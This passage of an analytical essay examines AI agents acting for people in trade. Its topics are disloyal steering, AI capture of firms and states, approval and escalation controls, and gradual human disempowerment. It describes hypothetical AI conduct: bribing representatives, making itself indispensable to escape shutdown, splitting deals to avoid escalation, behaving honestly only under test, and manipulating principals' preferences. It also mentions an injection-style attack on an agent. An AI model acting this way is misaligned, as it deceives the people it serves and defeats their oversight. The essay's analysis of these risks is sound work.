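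Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out as well as a legitimate security concern. It earns nearly $20 billion a quarter from advertising, according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*, and Perplexity points out that AI agents don't see adverts. Users may also need protection from Perplexity. A lawsuit filed in November alleges that its Comet browser sent the company the addresses of pages that people visited after they had turned off access to their browsing history, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. No court has ruled on that claim.

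An advanced AI that controls access to itself could choose which intermediaries it deals with. Suppose two of ten providers would accept bribes. A person who picked a provider at random would have a one-in-five chance of getting a disloyal representative. If the AI refused to deal with the other eight, citing security, everyone who traded with it would have one.

### When the counterpart captures a firm or state

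A firm that bargains for many people is a more tempting target than any one of them. Suppose a firm negotiates pay for 10,000 workers. An AI that persuaded it to accept $1 a day less for each worker would save $10,000 a day, and could offer the firm's managers $2,000 of that. The AI would have to corrupt 10,000 independent representatives one by one to get the same result, so pooling makes both trade and capture easier.

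States have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms may each gain a great deal from a rule, while the losses are divided among many people. If a rule earned an AI supplier $100 million and cost 50 million people $4 each, the supplier might spend tens of millions of dollars lobbying for it. Nobody else would spend more than $4 to stop it, even though the public would lose $200 million in total.

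There is evidence of regulatory capture among humans. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978, which protected the existing ones from competition. Even this case is ambiguous, because the regulators may have sincerely believed that competition would make air travel unstable. Nobody has yet seen an AI with its own goals capture a government, so any account of how one might do so is conjecture.

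Such an AI might not need to bribe anyone. It could persuade officials, though an experiment on choosing e-books is weak evidence of how well it would persuade ministers with advisers and rivals. It could also make itself indispensable. In Thompson's game of trade or theft, humans punish the AI only if punishment would harm them less than the theft does. If a state relied on an AI to run its hospitals and power grid, switching it off might do more harm than the thefts, and even honest officials might decide not to act.

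Krier hopes that representatives will make capture harder by organising the scattered majority. If each of the 50 million people in the example had an agent that could object for five cents, opposing the rule would cost them only $2.5 million in total. That would be a big improvement, unless the people were opposing the same company that supplied most of their agents.

Krier also acknowledges that a government can break its promises because no higher authority enforces them. He suggests automated audits of public spending and of regulators' dealings with industry. These would make secret payments riskier but do less to reduce dependence, which is usually already known.

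### Would customers abandon a disloyal agent?

Krier argues that competition will protect against capture by providers. If people can switch agents with almost no difficulty, they will quickly identify "parasitic" ones and leave.

Under the loyalty condition, competition raises the penalty for disloyalty but not necessarily the chance of detection. Suppose 15% of customers notice that an agent is steering them, about the share who noticed bias when Salvi's models hid their intentions. If half of those customers leave, the provider has a 7.5% chance of losing a customer each time its agent steers one. A $3 commission would then be worth taking unless the customer would bring in more than $40 of future profit. Someone paying $20 a month might well bring in that much, but someone using a free agent might not, in which case competition would protect paying customers much better than free users.

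Fifteen per cent may also overstate how often people would notice bias in ordinary life, because Salvi and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed any. In *Project Deal*, people with weaker agents got worse deals but rated them just as fair. Even businesses can struggle to detect overcharging. US regulators accuse Amazon of secretly adding surcharges to its advertising prices, of up to 50% on ordinary days and up to 250% during big shopping events. Amazon disputes this. Digiday notes that advertisers can see what they paid but not necessarily how Amazon set the price.

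Changing agents may also be hard. Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent to become more useful as it learns about its user over several years, and a new one would have to start again. Letting people transfer what the old agent learned would help, though they might not want to give another company such a full record of their lives.

Krier's argument is stronger if most people don't have to detect disloyalty themselves. Researchers can run the same request through an agent thousands of times, as Wu and colleagues did, and publish the results. A customer could then choose between models knowing that one recommended an overpriced flight 83% of the time and another 28%. The main weakness of such tests is that a provider could keep its agent honest whenever it seemed to be under test, or steer only the customers least likely to complain.

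### Duties of loyalty, user control and public agents

Banning the conflict of interest itself would also raise the chance of detection. Trustees and lawyers owe their clients a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests ahead of their own. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers owe their users a similar duty of loyalty. On its account, a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if it does no harm. Correcting an agent's bad answers doesn't end the breach, because the developer still has the same reason to produce more of them.

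A duty of loyalty would make disloyalty much easier to prove. Someone who suspected steering would only have to find the contract that promised the provider a commission, rather than show that a particular recommendation was worse than the alternatives. If auditors had a 10% chance of finding the contract, the $100 penalty in the first example would cost the provider $10 on average, more than three times the commission. Courts could still have trouble with subtler conflicts, such as a company's wish to keep people talking to its agent. The law would also do little about a bribe from an advanced AI if there was no contract to find.

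People could avoid the provider's conflict of interest by running their own agents, which is the main aim of Kapoor and colleagues. They call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. An agent that runs on its user's computer has no provider collecting commissions on each deal. But the open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested recommended sponsored flights nearly half the time when their instructions favoured sponsors, so controlling the model helps people only if they also control its instructions. The best models people can run at home are also weaker than the leading ones, so some people would have to choose between a loyal agent and a more skilled one.

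Publicly funded agents wouldn't need commissions or adverts, but a government that ran them would have its own interests. Someone disputing a tax bill might not trust an agent that belonged to the tax authority. Public defenders show that a state can pay people to oppose it, provided that it doesn't control how they argue. Vouchers for private agents would make the agents more independent of the state, but providers could again take commissions. The vouchers would work better if people could use them only with providers bound by a duty of loyalty.

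## Can humans stay in the loop without losing the savings?

A principal who worries that a representative is careless or captured could insist on approving every deal. But a representative saves time only on the steps it takes without waiting for its principal. *Project Deal* avoided the problem by letting agents trade without asking anyone, though people with more at stake would probably want to be consulted.

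### How much approval slows a trade

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows what that say costs. Suppose a fraction *f* of the work needs a human and the rest runs *s* times faster than a human could do it. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Suppose a deal would need 100 hours of human work. If a person still has to do one of those hours and a representative works 1,000 times faster, the other 99 hours shrink to about six minutes. The deal then takes about 1.1 hours, which is about 91 times faster. Even an infinitely fast representative could only make it 100 times faster, because the human hour would remain.

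| Share of the work that needs a human | Speed-up if the rest runs 1,000 times faster | Limit, however fast the rest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 10,000 |

When humans do 1% of the work, making the representative ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 91 times to 99 times. Halving the human share instead raises it from 91 times to 167 times. Time spent waiting for a human also counts, so a principal who needs one minute to decide but is asleep for eight hours delays the deal by eight hours.

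A representative can work on other deals while it waits for approval, so the limit is the principal's attention. A principal who spends an hour a day on approvals, at a minute each, can approve 60 deals. If only 1% of deals need approval, the representative can make 6,000 a day, though the counterparts in those 60 still have to wait.

### What people do when asked to approve

Waiting for human approval is worthwhile only if it catches bad decisions. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users by default before it acted. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with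 a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught just six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it believable that people tire of approving things but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He also describes an attack that he thinks no such check could stop, in which an agent follows routine-looking instructions to fetch a file that steals data. A counterpart could similarly disguise a harmful term.

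In the example of a thousand two-dollar deals, reviewing each one for a minute would cost the principal $500 worth of time. Catching 13.6% of the $200 in expected errors would save them $27. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $200, so reviewing every deal would lose money.

People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users may reject a plan simply because they want something different, but that is a good reason to ask them, because no automated check can decide what a principal wants.

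Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That works for programming, where users can often correct mistakes afterward. It would work less well for a representative that could agree to a binding contract before its principal had read any offers.

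The agent can also decide when to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A representative that knew when it was unsure would use its principal's attention well, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Authority without constant approval

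A spending limit is the simplest way for principals to keep some control without approving each deal. It causes no delay, and payment software can enforce it. But a limit of $100 per deal still allows losses of $100,000 over 1,000 deals, so the principal also needs a limit on the total. Neither limit covers promises that have no price, such as sharing medical records or never working for a rival.

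The representative could escalate unusual or irreversible deals by referring them to its principal. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using its models were irreversible. If humans handled just that share of the work, the speed-up in the earlier example would be about 111-fold. Trade would probably need more human involvement, because nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, and a signed contract is harder to undo than an edit to a program.

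A counterpart could also design its deals to avoid escalation, just as money launderers split cash deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report. Or it could trigger so many escalations that the principal starts approving them by reflex. Claude Code has both a fixed rule and an escalation rule. Anthropic designed Claude Code's check never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to outsiders. If the check blocks three actions in a row, the agent goes back to asking the user about each step.

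A cooling-off period lets the representative agree immediately and gives the principal, say, a day to cancel. This moves the wait to the counterpart, which can't rely on the deal until the day is over. To an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, that day would feel like almost three years, and it would probably charge for the uncertainty. A cooling-off period is nearly useless for sales of information, because the buyer can't give back what it has learned.

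Audits happen after deals are made, so they don't delay them. If ten of 1,000 deals are bad, a random check of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If there is a single ruinous deal, the chance is 10%, and the money may already be gone. Audits are therefore better at finding repeated small abuses, such as steering customers towards a sponsor, while spending limits and escalation protect better against rare large losses. Audits also depend on the auditor being able to recognise a bad deal.

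Finally, the principal can dismiss the representative. This gives a provider that wants to keep its customers a reason to take audits seriously. But dismissal doesn't cancel contracts the representative has already signed, and if the representative makes 6,000 deals a day, a principal who takes a day to notice a problem is left with 6,000 more. The threat of dismissal also weakens once the principal can't manage without the representative and has no good replacement.

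### When humans take part only as owners

A representative might begin by selling a human's work and later do the work itself. An advanced AI would then negotiate with the representative, receive the goods from it and pay the human, who had done nothing. Transaction costs would be very low, but the advanced AI would no longer need any human work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose their influence through changes like this even if no AI tried to seize power. They point out that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments depend on human labour. Around 60% of US national income goes to workers, and most people can afford to buy things because they work. If AI replaced that labour, companies and governments could prosper without the people they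 used to depend on.

Competition could also lead firms to drop the remaining human approvals. Suppose one firm keeps humans involved in 1% of each deal and works 91 times faster than people, while its rival drops them and works 1,000 times faster. The rival can finish a deal in an eleventh of the time, and customers in a hurry will choose it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage for this reason. Each principal might prefer a world with more oversight but still give up its own to avoid losing business.

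They expect a similar change in governments. Countries that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also be less responsive to its citizens. In the milder version of their scenario, "relative disempowerment", people grow richer but gradually lose influence over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

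Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-enabled coups, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to aligned AI could benefit people, because the AI might be wiser and less selfish than human decision-makers. He also thinks people would have time to notice a slow loss of influence and could use AI to help them respond. His reply works best if people act before they depend on the new arrangements, because a firm that had dropped human approval would find it costly to restore while its rivals still operated without it.

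### Could people live like retirees?

In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ian Turner asked what humans could offer in trade if machines could do almost everything better. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, answered that they would still have their property. Retirees live comfortably on savings, investments and government support without working. Similarly, people could sell or rent land, businesses and shares to AIs.

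Barnett's answer means that *G*, the AI's share of the gains from trade, could stay above zero after human labour had lost its value. But the same property would also count towards *T*, the AI's net gain from taking. Barnett thought the law could protect it, because few people live in fear that everyone else will rob them, even though any one person is far weaker than the rest of society. Turner doubted that human laws could bind a superintelligence, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have made laws that kept humans out of their habitats.

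In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would respect human property to keep theirs secure. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. This protection doesn't require humans to do anything useful, whereas Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour.

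Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI outgrows everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they can rob humans and still trust one another. It could also fail if AIs treated humans as a separate class, as American settlers treated Indigenous nations. Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokees was a mistake because it made other nations less willing to negotiate, but the Cherokees still lost their land.

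The comparison with retirees also leaves out some of what protects them. Many have working relatives, and the workers who pay for state pensions expect to need one themselves. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, a defender of the disempowerment argument pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. People who lived entirely on property would also have no wages to fall back on.

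Property could become harder to keep as the AI economy grew. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described how a family might live in luxury on an acre of land until others came to see it as wasteful, because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. If AIs bid up the price of an acre, families who rented would have to leave. Families who owned their land would become richer, but others would also gain more by seizing it. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument against humans keeping a small income from property forever.

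### Would human returns keep up?

Turner also objected that AIs would eventually own everything if they earned more on their capital than humans did. In the earlier growth example, even a gap of one percentage point a year would end a 99-to-1 human lead in about 460 years.

Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), expects such a gap. He compares humans to European aristocrats, who owned most of the land and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began but lost their dominance over the next 100 to 200 years. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways and went to newcomers. Millidge thinks investors can't easily buy a share of everything during such a change, because the fastest growth happens in young companies that outsiders can't invest in.

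Even small losses, if repeated, would greatly reduce the human share of wealth. If 1% of the value that human owners hold passes to AIs in each round of growth, the human share falls to half after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. Millidge suspects that established owners usually capture less than half of new value. At exactly half, their share would fall to 0.1% after ten rounds. He doesn't specify how long a round lasts, and he expects people to live better than they do now even as their share shrinks.

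Davidson answers that AIs can take a growing share only if they own capital or serve their owners badly. The industrialists who displaced the aristocrats could own factories, but if AIs can't own anything, whatever one human investor loses goes to another human. Competition doesn't require AIs to own capital either, since a person can let an AI invest without supervision and still own the profits. A commenter on Millidge's essay similarly argued that humans with well-aligned AI would be like aristocrats with a matching share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Being bad at managing money would then matter little, because their AI representatives would manage it as well as any other AI could.

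This conflicts with the proposals to make promises between humans and AIs more credible. Property rights would give AIs a stake in the law but would also let them build the independent fortunes that Millidge warns about. A government could tax those fortunes, though Davidson's suggested rate of over 50% on AI wages would weaken the AIs' reason to support the law.

Even if humanity kept its share of wealth, most people might not keep theirs. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers the argument that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return, which would freeze the distribution of wealth. But returns may not be equal. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and wider access to investments. Someone with no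 savings would have nothing to invest. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some capital, paid for by taxing AI, and let them spend only the interest. People would then depend on the state for the initial capital but not for yearly payments.

People can also own something without controlling it. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings had not simply lost power gradually. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and their successors gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. On that reading, the monarchy is a better warning about violent takeover than about gradual loss of control.

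### When a representative changes its principal's mind

Spending limits, audits and the power to dismiss representatives let people control them only if people's judgements are their own. A representative learns what its principal wants by asking questions, but the questions can change what the principal wants. For example, a house buyer may not have cared about natural light until an agent asked about windows.

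In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The parents can usually change what she wants, sometimes by pressure but often by explaining consequences or showing her something new. Economists generally treat preferences as fairly stable and leave the study of where they come from to other fields. A standard model of trade could therefore count a deal as a gain for someone even if the other side had changed what that person wanted.

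Suppose a person refuses to sell their health data for less than $50 a month, and nobody will pay more than $30. Their representative tells them that most people accept $30 and that the buyer has never leaked any data. If this is true and the representative hasn't left out anything important, the person might sensibly change their mind. But if it didn't mention that the buyer sells the data to insurers, it has manipulated the person to close a deal. The person may be equally satisfied in both cases, so asking whether they are satisfied wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

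A better test is whether the principal would still accept the change after learning what the representative said, what it left out and what it stood to gain. A representative that passes this test still carries out its principal's will, as a good doctor does when persuading a patient to have an operation. But a principal would need help to apply the test, perhaps from a second adviser that earned nothing from the deal. The principal could also keep a record of their original wishes where the representative couldn't edit it. The record would show that their wishes had changed, but not whether they had changed for good reasons.

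Davidson expects some natural protection, because people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. This seems plausible for visible harms such as addiction. It would do little about a slow change that affected everyone, since there would be no unaffected people to compare with. Kulveit suggests that adults may need some of the legal protection from manipulation that children have now. That would give governments more say over what people may hear, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with this power could also shape how its citizens understand the world.
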